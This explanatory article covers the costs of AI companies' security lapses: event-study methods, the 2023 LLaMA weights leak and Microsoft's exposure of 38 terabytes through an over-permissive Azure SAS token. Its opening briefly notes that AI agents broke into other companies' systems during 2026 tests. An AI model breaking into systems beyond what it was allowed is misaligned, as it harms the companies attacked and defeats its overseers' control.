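# Commercial and reputational fallout of AI companies' own security lapses

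## How the cost of a security lapse can be measured

Since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI) companies have repeatedly lost control of trained models, internal files and staff discussions, leaving them accessible to outsiders. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instruction) also broke into other companies' systems during tests. Each of these events is a security lapse, meaning a company's failure to control its own systems, data, models or agents, whether or not an attacker was involved.

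It is harder to establish how much a lapse costs the company than how bad it looks. A measurable cost is a loss with a figure or a dated decision behind it, such as a fine, a lost contract, a fall in value or a resignation, and with evidence that ties it to the lapse. Often there is no such evidence, but that does not show that the lapse cost nothing. Most AI developers are private and publish little about their finances, some grow so fast that lost sales do not visibly reduce their revenue, and the listed ones are so large that losing several billion dollars in market value can be indistinguishable from an ordinary day's trading.

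### Leaks, exposures and breaches

The starting cases are three lapses from 2023: the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, Microsoft's exposure of 38 terabytes of internal data, and the breach of OpenAI's staff forum. In a leak, confidential material reaches the public, by accident or through someone with access to it. In an exposure, a company leaves material where outsiders could reach it, whether or not there is any sign that anyone took it. In a breach, an outsider enters systems they had no right to use. One event can be all three in turn, as when an exposed password lets in an intruder who later publishes the files.

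Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that an AI model learns during training, and they are in effect the product. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying its maker or accepting the maker's rules. The maker cannot disable a leaked copy the way it can change a stolen password, but it still has its own copy and can keep selling access to the model. If a leak costs the maker money, much of the loss will be sales it never made, which do not appear in its accounts.

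### Who could impose a cost

Customers can cancel contracts or buy less, which would show up as a named lost account or slower revenue growth. Researchers have found this effect at ordinary companies. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, cites a 2018 finding by Lending, Minnick and Schorno that after a data breach, banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. For private AI companies, the usual public figure is annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Revenue from new customers can offset losses from departing ones, so a company can lose many customers and still report record annualized revenue.

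After a security lapse, investors in a listed company can sell their shares, and the share price falls within days. If the company is private, investors can only pay less per share at the next funding round, which lowers the company's valuation (the value of the whole company implied by that price).

Staff may resign over a security lapse. A resignation has a date, and sometimes the person publishes a letter giving the reason. Without a letter, a resignation is poor evidence of the lapse's effect, because people leave AI companies for many reasons.

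Regulators can fine a company or order it to change its practices. Regulatory action is the easiest consequence to tie to a lapse, because the decision normally states the amount and the grounds. However, it can come years later, and it depends on which law the lapse broke. Data-protection law covers personal data, so a data-protection regulator may have no grounds to penalize a company that loses only its own model weights.

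Apart from what these four groups do, the company also pays for investigation and repair, and a private company need not publish that cost. It is usually modest. Maréchal and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Romanosky of more than 12,000 cyber incidents, in which the average cost was 6 million dollars but the median was 170,000, because a few very expensive cases pulled the average up.

### Abnormal returns

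For listed companies economists have a standard tool, the event study. It compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return the share would ordinarily have had, a return being the percentage gain or loss over a period, usually one trading day. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, set out the usual version. The quantity of interest is the abnormal return, AR:

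AR = R − (a + bRm)

R is the share's actual return on the day, and Rm is the market's return on the same day, in practice the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500. b measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and a is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat. The part in brackets is the expected return, and AR is the actual return minus the expected return.

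The researcher estimates a and b by fitting a straight line to the share's returns against the market's over a period of trading days before the news. One of MacKinlay's illustrations uses 120 days. The researcher leaves out the days around the news because including the fall would lower the baseline used to measure it.

Suppose a share's expected daily return is 0.05% plus 1.1 times the market's return. If the market drops 1% on the day of the news, the share's expected return is 0.05% − 1.1%, or −1.05%. If the share drops 2.5%, its abnormal return is −1.45%. The lapse, or something else particular to the company, accounts for more than half of the fall, and the market accounts for the rest.

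One day is rarely enough. News may come out after the exchange has closed, or rumours may run ahead of it, so researchers take an event window of a few trading days and add up the abnormal returns inside it. For a window from the day before the news (day −1) to the day after (day +1), the cumulative abnormal return, CAR, is

CAR = AR(−1) + AR(0) + AR(+1)

With abnormal returns of 0.2%, −1.45% and −0.3%, the total is −1.55%.

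That total still contains noise, because share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to the event. If the typical size of these unexplained daily moves (their standard deviation) is s, the noise over n days is s times the square root of n. A longer window can capture a slower reaction, but it also includes more unrelated movement.

MacKinlay's example used the quarterly earnings announcements of the thirty companies in the Dow Jones index from 1989 to 1993. In the 238 cases where earnings were clearly below forecasts, shares fell on the day of the announcement by an average of 0.68% more than expected. That is about seven times the standard error of 0.098%, but the effect is unmistakable only because he averaged 238 cases. The noise in a single case is the standard error multiplied by the square root of 238, or about 1.5%, so a fall of 0.68% after one announcement would be unremarkable.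 MacKinlay therefore thought a test on one event was unlikely to be useful.

### What the method can detect at a company the size of Microsoft

A lapse at one AI company is exactly such a single event. Microsoft in September 2023 makes a good test of the method, because it is about as large as companies get. BNN Bloomberg put its market value at 2.69 trillion dollars later that autumn, after a rise of around 15% since the end of September, which implies roughly 2.3 trillion at that date. Take 2.4 trillion as a round figure for the month and 1.5% as the size of an ordinary unexplained daily move. Then

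2.4 trillion dollars × 0.015 = 36 billion dollars

An unexplained gain or loss of 36 billion dollars in a day was ordinary for Microsoft. Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2023) lists 7.43 billion shares, so this comes to less than five dollars a share. A loss far below 36 billion dollars can't be distinguished from ordinary price movements, so a lapse could have cost shareholders 5 billion dollars without a detectable effect on the share price.

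If anything, the 36 billion limit is too low. By convention, researchers accept an effect only when it is about twice the noise, which raises the threshold to some 70 billion dollars for a single day and about 120 billion for a three-day window. Even if Microsoft's noise were 1% a day rather than 1.5%, the single-day threshold would be about 47 billion. The 1.5% may be too high, because the market-data site Gale Finance puts the share's yearly volatility at 26.3% over the five years to April 2026, or about 1.7% a day, and that includes movements of the whole market, which the formula strips out.

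Lawyers face the same limit because securities-fraud cases usually concern the shares of one company. Brav and Heaton (2015), in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, argue that studies of a single firm detect only large effects and cannot average out other news that arrives at the same time. They add that the effects such studies detect tend to be too big. A modest true loss is statistically significant only on a day when chance also pushed the share price down, and the researcher counts that chance drop as part of the damage. So if an AI company's shares drop sharply after a lapse, the measured drop probably overstates the lapse's effect.

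Other news can also make the cost hard to measure. Microsoft's exposure became public on 18 September 2023, and on 19 September Microsoft (2023) announced a 10% increase in its quarterly dividend. Any measurement window that includes 19 September contains both events, and no formula can separate their effects.

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that an event study measures the cost investors expect from a breach, not the actual cost. Investors may overestimate or underestimate it. The guide also warns of a selection problem, since unannounced breaches never enter the sample, and changes in disclosure law have altered which breaches companies announce and how quickly.

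### The effect at ordinary companies

The study by Maréchal and colleagues is the most useful guide to how a lapse affects a share price. They analyzed newswire reports of cyber incidents between 2012 and 2022 and found an average cumulative abnormal return of −0.89%. This was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after they adjusted for the higher volatility around such news and the tendency of similar companies' shares to move together. Data breaches stood out, with an average loss of 1.3% of market value, or $1.9 billion.

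Earlier studies mostly reached similar conclusions, but Maréchal and colleagues think those conclusions were stated too confidently. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025), a paper on thefts from blockchain-based organizations, cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that found losses of 0.8% to 2.3% from the day before the news to the day after. It is less clear how long the damage lasts. Lending, Minnick and Schorno found shares still 3.5% behind after a year, while other research surveyed in the blockchain paper found no significant effect on performance over periods of up to five years.

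For Microsoft, the typical data breach loss of 1.3% would have been about 31 billion dollars, which is less than the ordinary noise in its market value on a single day. No event study could have confirmed a loss of that size. Microsoft's percentage loss may well be smaller because the company is so large, although Maréchal and colleagues found only weak signs that larger companies lose a smaller share of their value. If the loss is closer to a fixed sum than to a fixed percentage, it would be even harder to detect, since 1.9 billion dollars is about a twentieth of Microsoft's daily noise. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* gives a still smaller figure of 309 million dollars on the day of the report, with heavier losses for companies attacked for the first time and for news in influential outlets. Both conditions fit several AI companies.

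Pooling cases would help if there were enough of them. The noise for one company over three days is about 2.6%, and the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. A study would need about sixteen separate, comparable lapses at listed companies for a true average loss of 1.3% to be twice the noise, and it would still miss the effect about half the time.

Ordinary breaches may also be a poor comparison for lapses at AI companies. Many ordinary breaches involve customers' records, such as payment card numbers, whereas an AI company may lose model weights or its own plans. Investors could reasonably judge that loss to be much worse or nearly irrelevant.

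### Private companies and fast growth

OpenAI and Anthropic were private when their lapses occurred, so they had no daily share price to study. Investors put a value on such a company only at a funding round, and perhaps at an occasional sale of employees' shares. Rounds may be many months apart, and the event window must then cover the whole gap. Even for a share as steady as Microsoft's, with daily noise of 1.5%, six months of trading would produce noise of about 17%. A young AI company is surely less steady than that, and in six months it may release a new model, sign a large customer and lose a senior executive. A higher valuation at the next round shows that investors still wanted to buy, but not whether they would have paid more without the lapse.

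Revenue has the same weakness. Imagine a company with annualized revenue of 2 billion dollars that is on course to reach 6 billion within a year. A lapse drives away a tenth of the business it would have had, and it ends the year at 5.4 billion. The lapse has cost it 600 million dollars in annualized revenue, yet the public figure is growth of 170%, and the press will probably describe the company as unharmed. Comparing revenue before and after the lapse gives the wrong answer, because the right comparison is with the growth there would have been without it:

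cost = revenue without the lapse − actual revenue

Nobody can observe the first term on the right. An analyst can estimate it by extending the earlier growth trend, but if sensible forecasts for the year ranged from 5 to 7 billion, a shortfall of 0.6 billion would be well within the uncertainty of the estimate. The analyst could also compare the company with its rivals, but customers who leave one AI company often go to another. The rival's growth would then include sales that the first company lost, and the gap between them would exaggerate the damage. The news may also hurt rivals. Maréchal and colleagues cite research by Islam, Wang and others in which uncertainty rose at the competitors of companies under attack.

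For private companies, the best evidence tends to be a single dated decision, such as a customer suspending a contract and citing the lapse as the reason, or a regulator naming the lapse in an order. Such a decision shows that someone reacted, and sometimes how much money was involved. It may still overstate the cost if the customer was already planning to leave or quietly returns a few months later.

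## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights, 2023

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, makes most of its money from advertising, and in early 2023 it was not selling access to a language model. The LLaMA weights, leaked in the first of that year's three lapses, were already free to people Meta approved. It is therefore hard to identify a loss from the leak, and some observers think Meta gained.

### From approved researchers to a public torrent

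On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI), a set of four text-generating models ranging from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case to academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society. The licence barred commercial use.

Meta gave approved applicants the LLaMA weights as files to keep. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models on their own computers and let outsiders use them only through a website or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests), so they could cut off a user who misbehaved. Meta gave up that control over every copy it handed out. The copies were valuable because LLaMA performed well for its size. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that it matched or beat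 much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, in benchmark tests.

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link was a torrent, which has downloaders share pieces of the file with each other, so there was no central copy to delete. Someone also asked Meta to add the link to its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

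Meta asked GitHub to remove a copy that a user had posted, calling it unauthorized distribution, and the copy went offline. Clement Delangue, head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights. Such requests work on websites with an owner, but they do very little to stop a torrent. Meta did not deny the leak in its statement to Vice. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy.

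### Whether it was a lapse at all

Somebody ignored Meta's conditions on who could hold the LLaMA weights, and the files became public. In that sense, the weights leaked and Meta lost control of its model. But Meta had also sent the files to a large and varied group of outsiders, with only a licence to stop them from making copies.

In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published on 6 June (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They argued that LLaMA's protections were so slight that Meta should have known the model would spread, and they called its permissive distribution Meta's "choice". They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success, which suggests a motive for not guarding LLaMA very closely.

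Simple arithmetic supports them on foreseeability. If n people hold a file and each has a small chance p of passing it on, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If Meta approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.5% chance of sharing the weights, the chance of no leak would be 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%. The real number of recipients may have been quite different (the senators had to ask for it), but even a very trustworthy group of hundreds will probably leak. The developer shawwn (2023), who gave The Verge an interview about the leak on 6 March, said he had downloaded the weights from Facebook itself. The torrent contained the same files as Meta's servers, and the approved users differed from the torrent's users only in having promised not to share them.

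The leak was foreseeable, but Meta still lost control of the weights. Its takedown request suggests that it did not want them in general circulation, although this is weak evidence, because a request takes little effort and a company that wanted to keep its licence enforceable would send one anyway. The leak is probably best described as a security lapse that resulted from Meta's release policy, not from a failure of its defences against intruders. This distinction matters for the commercial and reputational damage, because customers and investors have much less reason to worry about a researcher breaking a licence than about an outsider breaking into a company's servers, which could expose everything else on them.

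### The senators' letter

The senators, who were the chair and ranking member of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta three months after the leak. They gave the company nine days, until 15 June, to answer nine questions.

The senators first asked whether Meta had assessed the risk of LLaMA reaching people it had not approved, how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used, and whom it had consulted. They also asked what Meta had done since the leak, including any takedown notices and any tracking of fraud and spam aimed at its own users, and what it had done in training to stop the model from helping with fraud, self-harm or cybercrime. On policy, they asked whether Meta had changed its rules on sharing models, whether it had considered offering access through an API, when it thought a model should stay private,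 and how it weighed risks before a release. Finally, they asked whether Meta had trained LLaMA on posts from Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and when it used personal data for AI research.

Those last two questions probably carried the most legal danger for Meta. The senators accused the company of failing to assess the risks properly, but they didn't name a law it had broken by losing the weights or threaten a penalty. They noted that Meta was already under a consent decree (a binding settlement) with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. If users' private posts had gone into the model, the leak might have become a privacy case. Meta's researchers had written that they used no proprietary or inaccessible data, and the sources they listed included Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and public code.

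Meta was not obliged to answer the two senators' letter, because only a subpoena can compel a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter to VentureBeat, but told employees at a company-wide meeting that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI. It is unclear whether Meta answered by 15 June, or whether the leak led to any later law or penalty.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told VentureBeat that the letter was meant to intimidate, with an unspoken "or else." He expected lawmakers to put pressure next on the companies that host open models. If he was right, other developers would have borne some of the consequences of Meta's lapse. Meta did not retreat, and a week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report by The Information that the company was working to make the next version of LLaMA available for commercial use.

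### Meta's shares in the days after the leak

Meta is publicly traded, so an analyst can calculate the abnormal return on its shares, which is the part that the market's movement does not explain. The torrent appeared on Friday 3 March, and Vice had reported the leak by Tuesday 7 March, so the natural window for measuring the return is Monday 6 and Tuesday 7 March.

The S&P 500 serves as the measure of the market. Culp (2023) reported in *Wall Street closes sharply higher, notches weekly gains as Treasury yields ease* that it closed on Friday at 4,045.64. The Monday and Tuesday closes come from the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/6/2023* (2023) and *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 3/7/2023* (2023). The simplest calculation assumes that Meta's share price ordinarily moves one for one with the index, so a is 0 and b is 1.

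| Trading day | S&P 500 close | Market return | Meta close | Meta return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 3 March | 4,045.64 | | $185.25 | | |
| Monday 6 March | 4,048.42 | +0.07% | $184.90 | −0.19% | −0.26% |
| Tuesday 7 March | 3,986.37 | −1.53% | $184.51 | −0.21% | +1.32% |

On Monday the market rose by 0.07% and Meta fell by 0.19%, a shortfall of 0.26%. On Tuesday the market dropped by 1.53% after the head of the Federal Reserve warned of faster interest-rate rises, while Meta lost only 0.21%, so it did 1.32% better than expected. The cumulative abnormal return is

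−0.26% + 1.32% = +1.06%

Meta was worth around 480 billion dollars, so this is a gain of about 5 billion. Technology shares often move more than the market. If b were 1.5, Meta's expected fall on Tuesday would have been larger, and the total would have been +1.8%.

Neither figure means much, because Meta's share price was volatile. Based on the daily closes in StatMuse's *what is the average price of meta stock in feb 2023*, the standard deviation of its daily moves that month was about 2.1%, excluding 2 February, when it rose 23% after the company's quarterly results. Part of that reflects the movement of the whole market, but it is a rough measure of noise. The equivalent over two days is about 3%, so a loss would have had to reach about twice that, 6% or some 28 billion dollars, to stand out. The 1.3% average loss that Maréchal and colleagues found after data breaches would have been about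 6 billion dollars for Meta, far too small to detect.

The choice of event window makes the leak's effect on Meta's share price even harder to measure. On the Friday that the weights were leaked in a torrent on 4chan, Meta's shares rose about 6% while the market rose 1.6%. Including that day gives a cumulative abnormal return of roughly +5.6%, which nobody would seriously attribute to the leak.

Other news that could have moved Meta's shares also fell inside the window. Before trading opened on Tuesday, Bloomberg (2023) reported that the company planned to cut thousands more jobs, possibly that same week, after a 13% reduction in November. Investors liked Meta's cost-cutting. When the company confirmed 10,000 job cuts on 14 March, its shares gained about 7% in a day. Also on Tuesday, the White House endorsed a bill that could let the president ban TikTok, one of Meta's main competitors, or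 force its sale. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) covered both the endorsement and the leak. The Fly put the layoffs and the senators' campaign against TikTok in the headline of its weekly summary of social media stocks. Either story could easily account for a gain of 1% and could have hidden a small loss from the leak.

The effect of the senators' letter is also hard to measure. According to StatMuse, Meta's share price rose 7.9% in June 2023, the month of the letter. That monthly figure rules out a collapse in the share price but shows very little else about the letter's effect.

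### Customers and staff

Customers are the only group for which the evidence indicates that the leak had almost no effect, rather than merely failing to show one. Meta charged nothing for LLaMA and forbade its commercial use, so there were no contracts or subscriptions to cancel. Its paying customers were advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, and the leaked files contained none of their records if Meta's account of the training data was accurate. At most, Meta lost the option of charging for this model later.

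None of the reports by Vice, CyberScoop, Guzman or VentureBeat says that anyone was dismissed, was disciplined or resigned over the leak. This is weak evidence that there were no such consequences, because the reports appeared within days or months of the leak and companies seldom announce discipline. Departures would be hard to interpret in any case. Meta was about to lay off thousands of people, and two of the researchers who built LLaMA, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left in spring 2023 to found the French AI company Mistral. The chance to start their own company could explain their leaving without the leak.

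### The case that Meta gained

In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked internal memo by a Google researcher under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". A moat, in business slang, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. The researcher argued that independent developers, working cheaply on top of LLaMA, were quickly catching up with Google's and OpenAI's models, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model once free ones were about as good. In his view, Meta was the one clear winner, because the leaked model was its own and developers around the world were in effect working for it for free.

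The argument depends on how Meta makes money. Developers who had the weights wrote tools for LLaMA and found cheaper ways to run and adapt it. The licence kept them from selling the results, but Meta could study what they published and use the ideas in its own products. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June that LLaMA, or the model underneath it, would power AI agents for small businesses and content creators to use in Meta's apps. Outsiders' improvements would then make those products better or cheaper. If good free models pushed down the price of AI, OpenAI would lose revenue but Meta would not. Companies that sell their AI directly, such as Anthropic, whose source code leaked in 2026, cannot count on the same effect.

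Plenty of work based on LLaMA followed. Researchers at Stanford University used it to build the chatbot Alpaca. In March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran the models on an ordinary laptop. Another derivative, Vicuna, became the language component of LLaVA, which also interprets images. Willison tried LLaVA's demonstration in April and found the results more impressive than those of MiniGPT-4, a similar system (*LLaVA*, 2023).

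It is less certain how much of this benefit to Meta came from the leak. Stanford had the weights under the research licence, so it could have built Alpaca without the leak, and the same may be true of other academic projects. The leak gave access to hobbyists, small companies and programmers outside universities, who would have waited a long time for approval or never received it. This large group wrote some of the most widely used tools, so the leak's contribution was probably substantial. But the Google researcher was describing the effect of open weights in general, and a deliberate public release would have produced most of that effect.

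Meta's next step fits the idea that it had gained from the leak. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2 and allowed free commercial use, except by companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users. Those companies, which included its largest rivals, needed Meta's permission. If Meta had thought the leak harmful, it would more likely have tightened access. Still, it may have been heading this way already. Its AI laboratory had favoured openness since Yann LeCun founded it in 2013, and in its February announcement Meta spoke of "democratizing" access to such models. The leak may have brought the decision forward by showing how much demand there was and leaving less to protect, but no dated decision links Llama 2 to it. Meta's share price rose by more than 60% between the end of February and the end of June 2023, but no measurable part of that rise can be attributed to the leak.

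### What Meta gave away, and who bore the risk

The opposing view is that Meta lost an asset and that other people took on the danger. The asset can be priced, if crudely. In their paper on LLaMA, Meta's researchers reported that training the largest version took about 1.02 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour's work by one of the specialized chips used for AI. At an assumed rental price of 2 dollars an hour,

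1.02 million × 2 dollars ≈ 2 million dollars

Training the largest LLaMA model cost an estimated 2 million dollars, or about nine minutes of Meta's 2022 revenue of roughly 117 billion dollars. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the smaller versions, and the full cost was surely several times higher. Meta did not have to make the model again after the leak, but it lost exclusivity, which did not last long for language models in 2023. By early June the Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, considered even better. On that evidence, Meta, which was not selling LLaMA, lost at most about three months' lead over free alternatives.

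The risks to other people are harder to dismiss. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the ordinary public but open to any malicious actor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the spread of such models to rolling dice, because nobody knew everything they could do and each new copy gave someone another chance to find a dangerous ability. The senators reported that LLaMA would write a note from a supposed son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, and that people were already using it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Victims of such fraud would bear the losses themselves, while Meta would pay only for harm that came back to it, such as extra spam on Facebook.

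In June 2023 the evidence of actual harm was thin. The senators themselves wrote that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen", and their examples were a test prompt, some Tinder chats and a Stanford chatbot that its makers had taken down. Vipul Ved Prakash, who helped create a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers had far cheaper methods than language models. His company, Together, was building open systems modelled on LLaMA, so he had an interest in open models, just as Clark's company had an interest in closed ones. Manning thought the release was an acceptable risk because LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models. He added that the release had made little difference to the spread of the technology, since Falcon was also available. That argument is more convincing for June than for March, when LLaMA was the most powerful model anyone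 could download.

Vincent (2023), in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, reported the same split in the week of the leak between observers who expected harm and those who expected wider access to make AI safer. Neither group could make Meta pay for the leak's effects. Shareholders had no reason to value the company less because of harm to others unless they expected lawsuits or regulation.

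Meta kept releasing weights after Llama 2, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

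## Microsoft's exposure of 38 terabytes of internal data, 2023

Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed internal files through a download link that gave access to far more than the models they meant to share, whereas Meta had chosen to send its weights to outsiders. Microsoft and Wiz, the cloud-security firm that had found the link three months earlier, disclosed the exposure on 18 September 2023. It was embarrassing for a company that sells both cloud storage and security software, but no customer, investor, employee or regulator is known to have responded in a way that measurably hurt Microsoft.

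### How one link opened a whole storage account

The link was in robust-models-transfer, a public GitHub repository (a folder of code) where Microsoft's AI research division offered free image-recognition models. The division instructed visitors to download the models from an address in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. That address contained a shared access signature (SAS) token.

The creator of a SAS token chooses which files it covers, what its holder may do with them and when it expires. The creator's computer signs these settings with the storage account's secret key, and the settings and signature become part of a web address. When someone uses the address, Azure checks the signature and allows whatever the settings permit. It does not check who the user is, so anyone who copies the address has the same access as the intended recipient.

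According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the token on GitHub opened the entire storage account, gave full control over it and was valid until 2051. A token that could only read the model files would have been enough to share them.

Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and over 30,000 messages from 359 employees on Teams, the company's workplace chat program. The total size is a poor guide to the damage, because a password takes up almost no space and 30,000 messages, at about a kilobyte each, would fill less than a millionth of 38 terabytes.

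Permission to change the files was arguably more dangerous than permission to read them. The models were in a format that can contain code, which runs when a user loads the file. An intruder could have planted malicious code in them, and people who trusted Microsoft's page would have run it. Wiz described this as a possibility and did not report finding any altered files.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
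| 20 July 2020 | The link first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | The expiry date changes to 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft revokes the token |
| 7 July 2023 | A new token replaces the old one on GitHub |
| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft finishes its internal investigation |
| 18 September 2023 | Microsoft and Wiz publish their accounts |

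The link was public for about 1,070 days before Microsoft disabled it. The backups may have been exposed for less time, since neither company said when they were added to the account. The exposure would have ended in less than fifteen months, when the token was due to expire, but someone renewed it for another thirty years.

### Microsoft's account and Wiz's

Microsoft (2023) confirmed the lapse in a blog post but described it more mildly. It acknowledged an "overly-permissive" token, the backups of two former employees' workstation profiles, and those employees' Teams messages with colleagues. It did not mention the passwords, the keys or the 38 terabytes. It said the lapse had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, and that customers did not need to do anything. A spokesperson repeated the main points to the news site The Record, which reported them alongside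 Wiz's findings in *Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations*.

The most likely reason the exposed passwords to Microsoft services put no service at risk is that they no longer worked, because the two employees they belonged to had left the company. But Microsoft did not say when the employees left or whether the passwords had worked earlier in the exposure.

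The companies also disagreed about how far Azure's design was to blame. Microsoft said that neither Azure Storage nor SAS tokens had a flaw, and that users must handle the tokens as carefully as any other secret. Wiz argued that the design made such mistakes hard to notice. Azure has no record of a token because the creator's own computer produces it, so an administrator cannot look up which tokens exist. An administrator can cancel a token of the type used here only by replacing the account's key, which also disables every other token signed with it. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Microsoft sells Azure and Wiz sells tools for finding such tokens.

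Microsoft acknowledged in its own post that a routine scan of its public repositories had detected the link before Wiz contacted the company, but the finding had been wrongly marked as a false positive. Microsoft said it had since fixed the cause of that error.

Neither account establishes whether anyone else accessed the data before Wiz did. Shir Tamari, a Wiz researcher, told TechTarget that "practically anyone" could have found and exploited the exposure. Microsoft concluded that there had been no risk to customers but did not say whether anyone else had opened the files.

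Microsoft may not have been able to detect an intruder. Wiz explained that Azure logs the use of SAS tokens only if logging has been turned on for each storage account, at extra cost. Otherwise it keeps only summary figures, for up to 93 days. When Wiz reported the leak, those figures would have gone back at most to 21 March 2023, covering less than a tenth of the time the link was public. They would also have been hard to interpret, because people downloading the free models used the same token as any intruder would have. The lack of a known victim is therefore rather weak evidence that there was none.

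### Microsoft's shares in the week of the disclosure

Microsoft's shares fell on Monday 18 September, the day of the disclosure. Sumability's *Microsoft Corp. stock rises Monday, still underperforms market* reported that a small gain on 25 September ended six straight daily losses, which must have begun on Friday 15 September, before either company had published anything. The market rose 0.07% on the 18th, according to Quartz's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/18/2023* (2023), and a fund of large technology companies gained 0.3%, according to Zacks' *Stock Market News for Sep 19, 2023* (2023). Microsoft's abnormal return that day was therefore negative.

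Its size is easier to judge over the whole week, from the close on Friday 15 September to the close on Friday 22 September. The S&P 500 fell from 4,450.32 to 4,320.06, working back from Quartz's figures for the 18th and from Quartz's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/25/2023* (2023). Microsoft ended the week at $317.00. Its starting price was about $330, an estimate based on the one-month change in Zacks' *Microsoft (MSFT) Surpasses Market Returns*. With the same simple assumption as for Meta, that the share moves one for one with the index, the sums are

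market return = (4,320.06 − 4,450.32) ÷ 4,450.32 = −2.9%

Microsoft's return = (317 − 330) ÷ 330 = −3.9%

abnormal return = −3.9% − (−2.9%) = −1.0%

The shortfall is unremarkable, even though 1% of Microsoft's market value was about $25 billion. At 1.5% a day, the noise over five trading days is about 3.4%. The estimate is also sensitive to the assumptions. If Microsoft's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the index, the abnormal return shrinks to −0.4%. If the starting price was $335, it grows to −2.5%, which is still within the noise.

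Several other events could have moved the price that week. The Federal Reserve met on 19 and 20 September, and Quartz attributed the market's difficulties to investors' growing belief that interest rates would stay high. News that Panos Panay, who ran Microsoft's Windows and devices business, was leaving became public on the same Monday as the exposure. Microsoft announced a dividend increase on the Tuesday and presented its Copilot AI assistant at an event in New York on the Thursday.

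The options market gives a little more information, because options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price, become more expensive when traders expect larger price swings. According to Options Analysis Suite's *MSFT Options History* (2023), the month's busiest day for Microsoft options was 21 September, the day of the Copilot event, and the sharpest rise in expected swings came on 25 September. If traders had thought the exposure might lead to something much worse, both would probably have come on the 18th or 19th. This makes a large loss less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

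### Customers, staff and regulators

The trade magazine CRN looked for fallout among businesses that resell and manage Microsoft's products. In *Microsoft AI Research Team 'Accidentally' Exposes 38 Terabytes Of Private Data*, David Stinner, president of one such business in Buffalo, New York, said he was concerned by the mistake but heartened that it had not affected services for partners or customers. He also warned that sloppy data handling could destroy reputations. He did not say that he or his clients would buy less from Microsoft, and CRN named no customer that had left.

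CRN also quoted George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, who said customers were telling him that Microsoft was putting them at risk. CrowdStrike competes with Microsoft for those customers, and Kurtz cited the hacking of US government email, not the AI team's link.

Microsoft's revenue figures cannot show whether the disclosure reduced sales. The company reported revenue of 56.5 billion dollars for the quarter ending 30 September 2023, up 13% from 50.1 billion a year earlier, but only twelve days of that quarter came after the disclosure. Even over a full quarter, losing a contract worth 100 million dollars a year would have reduced revenue by 25 million, or 0.04%.

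No disciplinary action or resignation over the exposure has come to light. Microsoft called the mistake inadvertent and did not name the researcher responsible. The two people whose backups were in the account had left the company by September, so their departures cannot be read as a reaction to the news. The 359 employees whose messages were exposed had more reason to complain than any customer, but none is known to have made a claim.

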